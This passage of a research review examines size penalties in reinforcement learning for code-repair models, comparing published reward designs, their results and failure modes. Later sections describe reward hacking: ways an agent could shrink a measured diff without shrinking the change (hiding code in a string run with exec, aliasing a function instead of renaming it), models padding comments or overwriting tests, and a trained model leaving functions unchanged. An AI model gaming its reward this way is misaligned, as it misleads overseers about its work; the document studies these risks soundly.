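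They do find one problem that tests normally miss. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known security flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safer version was already available in 87% of the cases where agents chose a flawed one. Since the program usually behaves the same with either version, a test-based reward would not favour the safer one.

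Evidence that models use unnecessary libraries comes mainly from short standalone programs. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models often import large data-science libraries for simple calculations. In 35% to 45% of the tasks for which they imported NumPy, a library for numerical computing, the reference solution did not use it. The import may still have been reasonable in some of these cases. If NumPy is already installed in the test environment, a correct solution passes the tests whether or not it imports NumPy, so the reward has no effect on this habit.

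In the over-editing figures from Zhu and colleagues, 3.2% of large repairs added backup resources. The study labels these repairs "dependency fallback", so the figure is easy to misread as evidence about adding packages. The repairs add code to cope without a resource, which is almost the opposite of adding a dependency.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (October 2026) describes itself as the first study to directly measure unneeded packages in agents' work. It runs the program and records which packages the program uses, which is more reliable than counting the packages that a project lists.

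Adding fewer packages would not necessarily make patches better. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tested whether agents call a repository's existing functions when they build new features, and found that they systematically reuse too little. An agent with this habit might respond to a ban on new packages by writing its own date parser or encryption code. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would penalise a new package only if the project's existing packages or the language's standard library could do the job. If a task required checking a digital signature, the benchmark would penalise an agent that wrote its own cryptography to avoid adding a package.

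## Does penalising diff size shrink edits without losing correctness?

On single-function tasks, models trained with a penalty for large edits usually change much less code than models trained on test results alone, and they pass the tests about as often. There is much less evidence for whole repositories. One training run on repository tasks includes such a penalty, but its developers did not measure the penalty's effect.

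A diff-size penalty is any reward term that lowers the score as the patch grows. Four published designs differ in how strong the penalty is, when it applies and what they compare the patch with.

### How large must the penalty be?

Take the group of 20 attempts at the web shop's task again, in which local fixes pass with probability 0.5 and broad rewrites with probability 0.7. Suppose a rewrite that passes now loses an amount *c*, while a local fix that passes still gets 1 and every failure still gets 0. The average rewards are:

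- local fix: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- broad rewrite: 0.7 × (1 − *c*)

The average rewards for rewrites and local fixes are equal when 1 − *c* = 0.5 / 0.7, which gives *c* ≈ 0.29. GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward in the group and divides by the same standard deviation, so the kind of attempt with the higher average reward also has the higher average advantage. Training therefore still favours rewrites at *c* = 0.2, where they average 0.56, but favours local fixes at *c* = 0.4, where rewrites average 0.42.

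In general, the break-even penalty is 1 minus the ratio of the local pass rate to the broad one. If both kinds of edit always pass, it is zero, and even a tiny penalty favours the smaller edit. If local fixes pass 10% of the time and rewrites 70%, it is 0.86. A penalty large enough to favour local fixes can also lower the overall pass rate. In the web shop example, a model that switched entirely to local fixes would pass 50% of the time instead of 70%, unless training also made its local fixes better.

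The break-even penalty depends on how the reward function scores failures. If the penalty also applies to failed rewrites, the average reward for a rewrite is 0.7 − *c*, so the break-even penalty is 0.2. If failures receive a nonzero reward, the 0.29 figure is a fraction of the difference between the rewards for an unpenalised pass and a failure.

### Subtracting the excess edit distance

Zhu and colleagues subtract the excess edit distance directly from the reward:

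- a repair that passes scores 0.1 − excess
- a repair that fails, or is not valid code, scores −0.2

A minimal fix scores 0.1, which is 0.3 more than a failure. The break-even in the web shop example is therefore an excess of 0.29 × 0.3, or about 0.09. This penalty is strict, given that GPT-5.5's passing repairs averaged an excess of 0.299 on the same researchers' benchmark. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than a failure. Attempt 2 at the basket bug, which adds a two-line check to a five-line function, has an excess of 0.32 and would score −0.22.

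With this reward, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the programs with planted bugs described earlier, sampling 16 attempts at each. They compared the result with three methods that learn from example repairs:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the minimal fix.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model write eight repairs, then trains it on the three smallest that pass.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the smallest of its passing repairs to the largest.

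The table gives results for the kinds of bugs used in training and for 20 other kinds. The last column is the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Excess | Pass@1, new kinds of bugs | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.932 | 0.002 | 0.458 | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
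| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 0.782 | 0.100 | 0.780 | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 0.752 | 0.021 | 0.787 | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning looks ideal on the kinds of bugs it was trained on, but on new kinds it fails on more than half the programs. Its excess there is tiny, but is measured only on the repairs that pass. It also lowers the model's LiveCodeBench score by almost half. DPO matches reinforcement learning on new kinds of bugs but leaves almost twice the excess. Reinforcement learning had the advantage of 16 attempts per program instead of eight, but with eight it still reached a Pass@1 of 0.763 and an excess of 0.030.

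The same training without a penalty produced a model with a Pass@1 of 0.735 and an excess of 0.189. The penalised model solved 19 more of the 400 test programs, with about a quarter of the excess. Chance could explain some of the 19, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced correctness.

When Zhu and colleagues put exactly one bug in every program, training with the penalty reduced excess from 0.089 in the untrained model to 0.024, while Pass@1 went from 0.745 to 0.753. The penalty therefore made the model's edits smaller than before training, rather than only keeping them from growing.

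These tasks suit a penalty because undoing the planted bug always restores a correct program, so the model never has to choose between a small edit and a correct one. Zhu and colleagues give this as the main reason their "edit only" version, which drops the bonus for correctness, still reached a Pass@1 of 0.775. If that version kept the −0.2 score for failures, the tests still affected its reward. A reward for small edits alone would be highest for a model that changed nothing.

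Editing less seems closer to a habit than a new skill. The researchers got nearly the same result by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model. With the largest adapter they tried, the model reached a Pass@1 of 0.797 and an excess of 0.051. With the smallest, the excess was 0.166.

The training also reduced excess editing in another language and on bugs that people had made. On single-method Java bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults, the 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and its pass rate from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in the same way had its excess fall from 0.105 to 0.074 and its pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The models solved so few of these bugs that the figures for edit size probably describe only the easiest ones.

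### Penalising size only when most attempts pass

Ke and colleagues designed their penalty so that it would not interfere while the model is still learning to solve a task. Their method, EA-GRPO (Edit-Aware GRPO), first checks what share of the group passed. Below a threshold α, the reward is the usual 1 or 0. At or above it, each passing repair receives

reward = 1 − β × penalty

penalty = σ((edit cost − mean edit cost) / standard deviation of edit costs)

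The mean and standard deviation cover only the passing repairs in the group. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so an unusually large edit has a penalty near 1 and an unusually small one has a penalty near 0. Failing repairs still score 0. The formula needs no reference fix because it compares the model's repairs only with the original code and with each other.

The main experiments use α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. With eight attempts per task, at least seven must pass before the penalty applies. In the web shop example only 60% of attempts pass, so the penalty would not apply and the rewrites would keep their lead. EA-GRPO never makes the model give up a large amount of correctness for a smaller edit, because it penalises edit size only when the model can nearly always solve the task.

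With a β of 0.05, even the largest edit loses at most 5% of the reward, far below the break-even of 0.29. This small penalty can still be enough to favour smaller edits, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at the basket bug pass. Four make the minimal fix, with an edit cost of 0.2, and four also add the check for a missing basket, with an edit cost of 0.6. The penalties are 0.27 and 0.73, so the rewards are 0.987 and 0.963. Every reward differs from the mean of 0.975 by about 0.012. The standard deviation is also about 0.012, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as those for passing and failing attempts in the first example with this bug.

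Because every attempt passed, the rewards differ only by edit size, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference into advantages of +1 and −1. In any group where every attempt passes, β cancels out. Raising it to 0.25, for example, would make both the gap between the rewards and the standard deviation five times as large, so the advantages would not change.

A single failure changes this completely:

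| Group of eight | Minimal fix | Fix with extra check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minimal, four with the check | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Four minimal, three with the check, one failure | +0.41 | +0.34 | −2.64 |

In the second group, the failure accounts for nearly all of the variation, and the minimal fix scores only slightly better than the larger one. With β = 0.05, the penalty therefore decides which attempts are favoured when they all pass, but has almost no effect otherwise.

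Ke and colleagues' appendix confirms the premise, though they do not explain the small weight in this way. Their formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation, and the training settings list this normalisation as switched on. Their ablation is also consistent with the explanation. When they removed the threshold and kept β at 0.05, Pass@1 on Python was 90.7% instead of 91.2%, and fix_1@1, the share of attempts that are both correct and minimal, was 81.7% instead of 81.6%. The threshold makes little difference at this weight because the penalty has little effect in groups with failures. The threshold should matter more with a heavier penalty.

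The next table compares the models trained with EA-GRPO with those trained by plain GRPO on test results alone.

| Model and language | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, EA-GRPO | fix_1@1, GRPO | fix_1@1, EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.52% | 79.05% | 34.27% | 67.96% |
| 7B, Python | 89.82% | 91.19% | 47.44% | 81.62% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.90% | 52.64% | 18.55% | 37.40% |
| 7B, Verilog | 68.37% | 68.66% | 8.49% | 68.11% |

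Minimal repairs became at least 1.7 times as common in all four cases. For the 7B model on Verilog, 99% of passing repairs were minimal, compared with 12% under plain GRPO. Pass@1 hardly changed in three of the cases and rose by almost five points in the fourth. Because the two sets of runs differed only in the reward, these results are the clearest evidence that a size penalty need not reduce correctness.

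The penalty does not work equally well everywhere. For the 3B model on Verilog, 71% of passing repairs were minimal after training with the penalty, slightly less than the 74% before any training. In that case, the penalty mostly prevented the damage that plain GRPO does. For the 3B model on Python, the chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts was 81.1% after training with the penalty, compared with 86.5% before training and 88.4% under plain GRPO. This loss barely appears in Pass@1, but a user who samples several repairs and keeps the best would notice it.

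Ke and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps the model find the faulty lines and reuse the rest. In the rounding problem described earlier, where plain GRPO produced a shorter but wrong function, the model trained with EA-GRPO only swapped the two rounding functions. In the Verilog speed test, it accepted 60% of the guessed tokens, up from 50% before training, and wrote about 15% faster.

### Multiplying a test score by a size score

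Planted bugs have tiny fixes, but many real changes are larger, so *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) scales the penalty by the size of the developer's own edit. To see what happens when one model edits another's code, the researchers had four open-weight models each edit their own code, one another's code and code by Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the editor changed the other model's code more than its own, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant.

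Their reward multiplies two scores:

reward = similarity × execution

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer)

D is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The execution score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before and still pass, and up to 0.4 for tests that failed before and now pass.

An edit as large as the developer's has a similarity of 1 / 1.33, or 0.75. For an edit that changes twice as many characters on twice as many lines, D is about four times as large and the similarity falls to 0.43. Because the scores are multiplied, an edit that breaks the build earns nothing, however small it is. In the web shop example, if we ignore partial credit for failures and assume that the local fix is as large as the developer's, rewrites earn less on average than the local fix when their similarity drops below 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.54. They reach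 that point when they change about 1.6 times as many characters and lines as the developer did.

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B, the most heavy-handed of the five editors they had compared, on 355 tasks from merged pull requests in Rust projects. For each task, another model first rewrote one function in its own style, and Olmo then had to make the pull request's change to that function. The table shows the results on functions from projects not used in training.

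| Author of the original code | Characters changed, before → after | Passed all tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 413 → 233 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 414 → 201 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 376 → 221 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B itself | 291 → 166 | 24.1% → 20.3% |

Edits shrank by 41% to 51%. The pass rate rose except on Olmo's own code, where it fell by three tasks out of 79. On code by Claude Haiku 4.5, the pass rate rose from 12.4% to 20.9%.

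Smaller edits can help a weak model pass tests because each addition could break something. One task required a function to handle one more type of processor. The trained model added only the missing case, while the untrained model also invented a type definition with invalid syntax, so the project no longer built.

The reduction of about half overstates how much smaller successful edits became. The averages include failed edits, and the trained model returned the function unchanged in about a fifth of all tasks. Among tasks the model solved both before and after training, the average edit fell from 93 characters to 74 on Qwen's code and from 157 to 106 on GPT-OSS's code, but rose from 94 to 96 on Olmo 3.1's code. The largest reductions therefore came from tasks the model failed before training, after training, or both.

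We also cannot attribute the higher pass rates to the similarity score, because Zhong and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one but not with a model trained on the execution score alone. Such a model might have passed more or fewer tests.

### A capped penalty for repository tasks

*BoostAPR* uses a penalty in training on whole repositories. It works with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and with real GitHub issues from the SWE-Gym collection. Each sampled patch receives a target score:

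target = execution score − γ × min(η × edit size, r_max)

The execution score depends on whether the patch applies and what share of the tests it passes. The penalty grows in proportion to the size of the edit, at a rate of η, up to a cap of r_max, and γ sets its overall weight. For example, if η were 0.01 per line and r_max were 0.3, the penalty would stop growing at 30 lines, so patches of 40 and 400 lines would receive the same penalty.

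A cap prevents the penalty from outweighing the test reward on tasks that require a lot of code, but it also limits how strongly the penalty can discourage large edits. The penalty also applies to failed patches, so the break-even penalty in the web shop example would be 0.2 if failures otherwise scored 0. If the maximum weighted penalty were below 0.2, the rewrites would still earn more reward however large they grew. *BoostAPR* does not give the values of γ, η or r_max, so we cannot tell how strong the penalty was.

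The penalty also affects the repair model only indirectly. The target scores are used to train a second model to score patches, and its scores are the main reward for the repair model. This second model receives only the patch, without the issue or the surrounding code. It could learn to give long patches lower scores even without a penalty, because long patches fail more often across tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of solved tasks rose in three steps:

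| Stage of training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| After training on worked examples | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| After reinforcement learning with the patch-judging model | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| With a further model that assigns credit to individual edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

Defects4J consists of Java bugs, while the training tasks were in Python. These large gains show that a training recipe with a size penalty can improve correctness on repository tasks. But none of the ablations removes the penalty, and *BoostAPR* reports no average patch sizes before or after training. A separate GRPO run with the same base model and training tasks solved 36.1% of SWE-bench Verified, but it used a different training algorithm, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the penalty's effect either. The penalty may have made patches smaller or been too weak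 to matter.

### Can a prompt do the same job?

Training a model to make small edits is worthwhile only if it works better than asking for them, which takes almost no effort. Asking works well on single functions with planted bugs. Asking leading models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. Zhu and colleagues found that the same request to five open-weight models without extended reasoning reduced their average excess from 0.176 to 0.121 and raised their Pass@1 from 0.788 to 0.828.

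The wording makes a large difference. The researchers tried several instructions on Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.803 | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug first, then fix it | 0.813 | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.808 | 0.035 |
| Change no more than three lines | 0.793 | 0.024 |

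An excess of 0.024 is as low as the trained 4-billion-parameter model achieved on programs with a single bug. This comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that a good prompt may achieve much of what the penalty does on such tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their trained model with the same untrained model under these instructions. The three-line limit also suited these tests because no planted bug required changes to more than two lines, which a real user could not count on.

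In other experiments, prompts had much less effect. Ke and colleagues added the sentence "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code." For the 7B model on Python, this raised fix_1@1 from 60.7% to 66.5%, compared with 81.6% under EA-GRPO. In the other three cases, fix_1@1 changed by less than two points, and in one of them it fell. GPT-4's fix_1@1 on Verilog rose more, from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its Pass@1 dropped from 69.5% to 56.0%.

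Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo a stricter prompt that listed things to leave alone when possible, such as control flow, variable names and error-handling style. The average edit grew from 414 to 446 characters on GPT-OSS's code and from 376 to 438 on Olmo 3.1's code, but shrank from 413 to 400 on Qwen's. Pass rates rose from 12.4% to 19.3% on Haiku's code but fell from 24.1% to 12.7% on Olmo's own.

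*PAFT* (2026) also finds that telling a model to keep its edits small does not reliably limit the size of its fixes for the Java bugs in Defects4J. It instead uses supervised fine-tuning that emphasises preserving the existing code. The resulting model made smaller edits than AdaPatcher, an earlier method for learning small repairs, and repaired more bugs on the first attempt (10.1% compared with 5.9%). Supervised training can therefore work on real bugs, even though the version that Zhu and colleagues tested failed on unfamiliar ones.

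The type of task may explain part of this disagreement. A bug planted in a short function has an obvious boundary, so "change as little as possible" is nearly all the instruction a model needs. When a pull request changes what a function should do, the model also has to determine how much of the function the change affects, and a weak model may get this wrong whatever prompt it is given. Goel and colleagues conclude from Luo and colleagues' survey that prompting for minimal patches barely helps on whole repositories, although the survey did not isolate the effect of the instruction.

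### Small models and mostly local repairs

The models in these training experiments have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, while the leading coding agents are far larger. Zhu and colleagues found that the excess fell steadily during training for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Nothing yet suggests that the penalty stops working as models grow, but 4 to 14 billion is a narrow range.

Three of the four designs were tested only on single functions. *BoostAPR* uses repository tasks, but its model writes the patch as one diff and does not explore the repository or run tests before submitting. None of the four experiments shows whether a size penalty shrinks the patches of an agent that works through a repository step by step and can create files, write tests and revise its own code.

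Ke and colleagues expect their method to carry over to large projects, because models normally edit these by writing patches instead of whole files, which already suits a preference for small edits. But their penalty is strongest when every attempt in a group passes, and long repository tasks produce fewer such groups. Some training pipelines, including Xiaomi's, discard these groups and would have to keep them to use the penalty.

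## What goes wrong when size is penalised?

A penalty on large edits can make a model leave out changes that the task requires, solve fewer tasks, or stop writing tests that a reviewer would want. Training experiments on single functions show the first two problems directly. For whole repositories, the evidence comes from models that were already trained and the patches they wrote, so it shows what a count of changed lines measures but not how training with a penalty would change an agent's behaviour.

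### Leaving out required changes

The clearest case of under-editing comes from Zhong and colleagues, who trained a model with a reward that multiplied a test score by a score for small edits. The model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases. These answers were all wrong, because the researchers had removed every task whose existing function already passed the tests for the new version.

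The trained model also often failed to carry a renamed identifier through a function. In one task, it had to replace the error type `LexError` with `Reject`. The untrained model did this, but the trained model kept `LexError` and made an unrequested change instead. Zhong and colleagues think the penalty makes the model more likely to skip an edit that seems minor, but they do not count the missed renames.

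The reward encourages the model to do nothing. An unchanged function has a size score of almost 1. If it still builds and passes the tests it passed before, it also gets 0.6 of the test score, for a total reward of about 0.6. A fully correct edit gets 0.75 if it is as large as the developer's, but only 0.57 if it changes 1.5 times as many characters and lines. A weak model that attempts an edit also risks breaking the build and getting no reward.

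This can't be the whole explanation, because an unchanged function often fails to build once the rest of the pull request is in place. Only 19% to 37% of the tasks that the trained model left unchanged built, depending on who wrote the original code. A function that still uses a deleted type name would normally fail too. Where there is an incentive to leave the function unchanged, it is easy to remove by withholding credit for old tests until at least one new test passes. Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues already use rewards that score an unchanged buggy function like any other failure.

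Zhong and colleagues address a related worry, that unchanged functions inflated the trained model's build rate. They compared the two models only on tasks where the trained model had changed something:

| Author of the original code | Edits that build, untrained | Edits that build, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34.3% | 42.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.3% | 39.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.7% | 40.9% |
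| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B itself | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The advantage holds everywhere except on the model's own code, where the two tie. So the edits the model does attempt have improved. The tasks it skipped were also harder. The untrained model passed an average of 6% to 17% of the tests on them, compared with 20% to 31% on the others. By skipping them, the model lost some correct answers, but probably not many.

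A size reward can also favour incomplete repairs when the tests are weak. Zhu and colleagues planted up to ten bugs in each training program and kept the program if it failed its tests with all the bugs in place, so the tests could miss some of the bugs. Suppose a 100-token function has two one-token bugs and the tests detect only one. Fixing both gives an excess edit distance of 0 and a reward of 0.10. Fixing only the detected bug gives an excess of −0.01 and a reward of 0.11, so training favours the incomplete repair. Capping the reward at 0.10 would remove this incentive.

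It is unclear how often this happened, but Zhu and colleagues report that, on unfamiliar kinds of bugs, 8.5% of correct repairs across all their training methods changed fewer tokens than the reference fix. Some of these repairs may be neat shortcuts, and others may have missed a bug.

### Too heavy a penalty

Ke and colleagues varied both the threshold that triggers their size penalty and the penalty's weight for the 7B model on Python:

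| Training | Pass@1 | fix_1@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.28% | 60.67% |
| Tests only | 89.82% | 47.44% |
| Threshold 0.8, weight 0.05 | 91.19% | 81.62% |
| Threshold 0.8, weight 0.25 | 88.78% | 77.93% |
| Threshold 0.5, weight 0.2 | 85.06% | 80.27% |

With the last setting, the model solved about 10 fewer of the 164 test functions (6 percentage points) than with the recommended one. That was slightly worse than before training, so the penalty cancelled all of the model's gains in correctness.

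The two runs differ in both threshold and weight, so the comparison does not show which one caused the worse results. Raising the weight alone from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered Pass@1 by 2.4 points and made minimal repairs rarer. Removing the threshold at a weight of 0.05 had almost no effect, but Ke and colleagues tested no other low threshold at that weight, and they ran each setting only once.

The two settings, weight and threshold, seem to matter most in combination. Suppose half of the passing repairs to a task are small and half are large. With a weight of 0.2, a small repair that passes earns 0.95 and a large one earns 0.85. Training then favours small repairs as long as they pass at least 90% as often as large ones. If large repairs pass 70% of the time, training favours small ones even if they pass only 64% of the time, and the model loses some correctness. With a weight of 0.05, small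 repairs would need to pass more than 68% of the time to be favoured. With a threshold of 0.8, the penalty would normally not apply to such a task, because too few attempts pass.

A light penalty with a high threshold therefore avoids most of the loss. But Ke and colleagues found that the best settings depend on how hard the training tasks are, and they have no automatic way to choose those settings.

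### Less variety between attempts

The size penalty made the 3B model less likely to solve a Python task within ten attempts. Its Pass@10 was 81.09%, compared with 88.43% after training on tests alone, a difference of about 12 of the 164 tasks. Going from one attempt to ten raised the success rate by 2 percentage points for the model trained with the penalty and by 8 for the model trained on tests alone.

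One possible reason is that a function can be rewritten in many ways but has few minimal fixes. A model that has learned to change one line may pick the same wrong line ten times, while a model that rewrites the function may fix the bug without locating it. Ke and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the run with a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, where allowing five attempts instead of one raised the solve rate by only 0.3 points.

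Only the 3B model on Python had a loss this large. In the other three combinations of model and language, Pass@10 was between 0.1 points lower and 4.5 points higher with the penalty than without it. Even for the 3B model on Python, the penalty increased the share of functions for which ten attempts included a repair that was both correct and minimal, from 42% to 71%.

Users may also be able to keep both behaviours. Zhong and colleagues trained only an adapter, and suggest switching it off for code where it does not help. A user could also switch it off when several small repairs have failed.

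### Shrinking patches in whole repositories

Luo and colleagues tested several ways to get smaller patches for SWE-bench Verified. They started from the results of four repair systems, Agentless, Moatless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, which had solved between 254 and 359 of the 500 issues. They report that three existing methods lost 49 to 217 solved issues:

- Atomizer separates a commit that mixes several purposes into single-purpose changes. It has no training for small edits.
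- AdaPatcher locates the bug and learns from pairs of repairs to prefer the smaller one.
- PRepair is the method of Ke and colleagues, with its penalty on edit size.

They also asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten each patch. The table gives the range of losses across the four systems and the average number of changed lines relative to the developer patch.

| Method | Trained to make small edits | Solved issues lost | Changed lines above the developer patch |
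|---|---|---|---|
| Original patches | | | 242% |
| Prompted Claude | No | 29 to 44 | 18% |
| Atomizer | No | 160 to 217 | 294% |
| AdaPatcher | Yes | 50 to 89 | 106% |
| PRepair | Yes | 49 to 102 | 156% |

The largest losses came from Atomizer, which has no size objective and did not make the patches smaller on average. Luo and colleagues explain that it often drops code the fix needs.

The poor results of AdaPatcher and PRepair are also weak evidence about size penalties. Both use small models trained to repair single functions. Luo and colleagues gave them the issue and the relevant code but not the existing patch, so they had to solve each issue again, and they were compared with systems built on much larger models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. A fair test would compare each method with the same small model trained without a size objective.

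The prompted model gives better evidence that shortening a patch is risky, since it was given a working patch and still broke more fixes than it repaired. Training on examples of concise patches can make this worse. An early version of Luo and colleagues' refiner, trained only on such examples, solved an average of 276 issues, compared with 293 for the same model without that training.

### Size as a guide to what is needed

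A size penalty works best if large changes tend to be unnecessary. Goel and colleagues checked this on 14,591 blocks of code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 2,607 were outside every function that the developers had changed, so a developer would probably not have written them.

Size did not distinguish these blocks from blocks inside the developers' functions. In a random pair with one block of each kind, the outside block was larger only 47.8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.478), which is no better than chance. The removal test, which checks whether the grading tests still pass without the block, ranked such pairs correctly 71.8% of the time, counting ties as half.

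Neither figure directly measures whether a block is necessary. An agent may fix a bug equally well in a different function from the one the developer changed, and it can add unnecessary code inside the function the developer changed.

Comparing blocks also somewhat understates the value of size penalties, because they act on the whole patch, where size does carry some information. The share of a patch outside the developers' functions had a correlation of 0.25 with the patch's length relative to the developer patch, and of 0.40 with the share of lines that were unneeded in the removal test. A length penalty would therefore tend to penalise broader patches, but with many mistakes. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol write 0.86 and 0.84 times as many lines as developers, but GPT-6.1 Sol leaves a larger share of unneeded blocks.

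These results are compatible with the finding that developers nearly always preferred the repair with the smaller excess edit distance. Zhu and colleagues compared two passing repairs of the same planted bug, which had a known fix of one or two lines, so almost anything beyond that was surplus. In a repository, the amount of code a task needs varies much more, and a block's length mostly reflects what it does.

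### Tests, documentation and broad changes

A raw line count also penalises material that reviewers may want, such as tests. In Goel and colleagues' data for SWE-bench Verified, 60% of the lines that agents changed were in test files. An agent could therefore more than halve its penalty by writing no tests, without removing any unnecessary code. It would lose no reward by leaving them out, because the harness restores the official tests.

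Many of those tests are useful, as described earlier, so losing them would be a drawback. Penalising line count also discourages documentation, which some projects require with every change.

The obvious remedy is to count only code, much as the single-function experiments ignore comments and formatting. In a repository, this requires a rule for identifying test files, and an agent might put ordinary code in a file that the rule exempts.

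Some tasks need broad changes, which is why Zhu and colleagues exclude refactoring and new features from their study. Suppose the web shop wants to rename `basket_total` to `order_total`, and 12 other lines of code call the function. Renaming it properly changes 13 lines. An agent could instead leave the old function in place and add one line, `order_total = basket_total`. The tests would pass, but the code would then have two names for the same function. A size penalty favours this shortcut unless a test or another part of the reward rules it out.

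### Lowering the count without changing less

An agent can also reduce a measure of size without reducing the real change. The available tricks depend on what the reward counts:

- **Lines.** Python allows `if prices is None: return 0` on a single line. Writing the check from attempt 2 at the basket bug this way adds one line instead of two, with the same behaviour.
- **Tokens.** Python's own tokeniser treats an ordinary string as one token, however long it is. An agent could put fifty lines of code in a string and run it with `exec`.
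- **Added lines minus deleted lines.** Deleting fifty lines of working code would pay for fifty new ones.
- **The body of one function.** New code in a separate helper function would not count.

An agent could also replace its own code with a call to an outside package. A two-line diff might then add thousands of lines of code to the program.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) lists the string trick among ways to exploit code rewards but does not connect it with size penalties. Most of its entries on length concern the opposite problem, such as adding blank lines or empty documentation to make a solution look more substantial. The closest observed case also involves padding, with the GitHub Copilot model described earlier learning to add trivial comments when its reward favoured more edits.

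In the four training experiments with a size penalty, no model is reported to have learned to game the count. Two of the experiments include checks that would reveal some forms of gaming. Zhong and colleagues' reward multiplies changed characters by changed lines, so scattering tiny edits across a function does not help. On code written by Qwen, the average number of changed lines fell from 16.6 to 8.5, about as steeply as the number of changed characters. Zhu and colleagues penalised tokens but also measured changed lines, differences in the program's structure, and added branching and nesting. The model trained with the penalty also did well on these measures, which the reward did not include.

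These checks would not catch everything, and the training gave the models little opportunity to find unusual tricks. Zhong and colleagues' run, for example, had only about 33 training steps. Wong and colleagues' experiment with overwritten tests showed that a small model can discover a loophole without help if the reward is large enough. Combining several measures reduces the reward for the simplest tricks, but a long training run on whole repositories would be a much harder test.

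### What to compare the patch with

A penalty also depends on what counts as a small patch. The four training experiments use different standards:

| Standard | Used by | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the original code | *BoostAPR* | Only the original code | Penalises large changes that the task needs |
| A known minimal fix | Zhu and colleagues | Usually a planted bug | Seldom available for real issues |
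| The developer patch | Zhong and colleagues | A change that developers have made | The developers' patch may not be minimal |
| The average of the group's passing repairs | Ke and colleagues | Several passing attempts | Overlooks extra code that all attempts share |

The standard used to measure a change's size matters most when the task needs a large change. Suppose the smallest correct fix changes 40% of a function's tokens. Zhu and colleagues subtract this 0.4 from the measured size, so the fix earns the full reward of 0.1. If they penalised the whole distance from the original code, the fix would earn 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. That is less than the −0.2 given for a failure, so training would teach the model not to solve the task.

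This subtraction makes no difference when every attempt in a group passes, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, and subtracting 0.4 from every attempt's distance leaves the differences between them unchanged. The known fix therefore affects only how passing attempts compare with failed ones.

The developer patch also adapts to the size of the task and exists for most real issues, but using it as the baseline can leave room for unneeded code. On SWE-bench Pro, only about half of the developers' code is needed to pass the tests. The two models that Goel and colleagues studied wrote 9 blocks of code per task, compared with more than 12 for developers, so a penalty based on the developer patch would treat most of their patches as small even if much of the code was unneeded. Such a penalty can also be too strict on tiny changes. Under Zhong and colleagues' formula, if the developer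 changed 10 characters on one line, a model that also changes 10 characters on a second line sees its size score fall from 0.75 to 0.51. The same extra edit barely lowers the score on a change of 400 characters.

Comparing attempts with each other needs no reference. But if all eight attempts at the basket bug add the same unnecessary check, the check makes none of them larger than average, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. The comparison also doesn't account for how much the sizes differ. If half the passing repairs change 40 lines and the other half change 41, Ke and colleagues' formula gives them the same penalties as if the larger ones had changed 400.

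Researchers in AI safety met a similar difficulty when they tried to penalise side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the result of penalising an agent's impact on its environment depends on the baseline, the state with which the environment is compared. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, treat the baseline and the measure of change as separate choices and show that a poor choice of either can produce bad behaviour.

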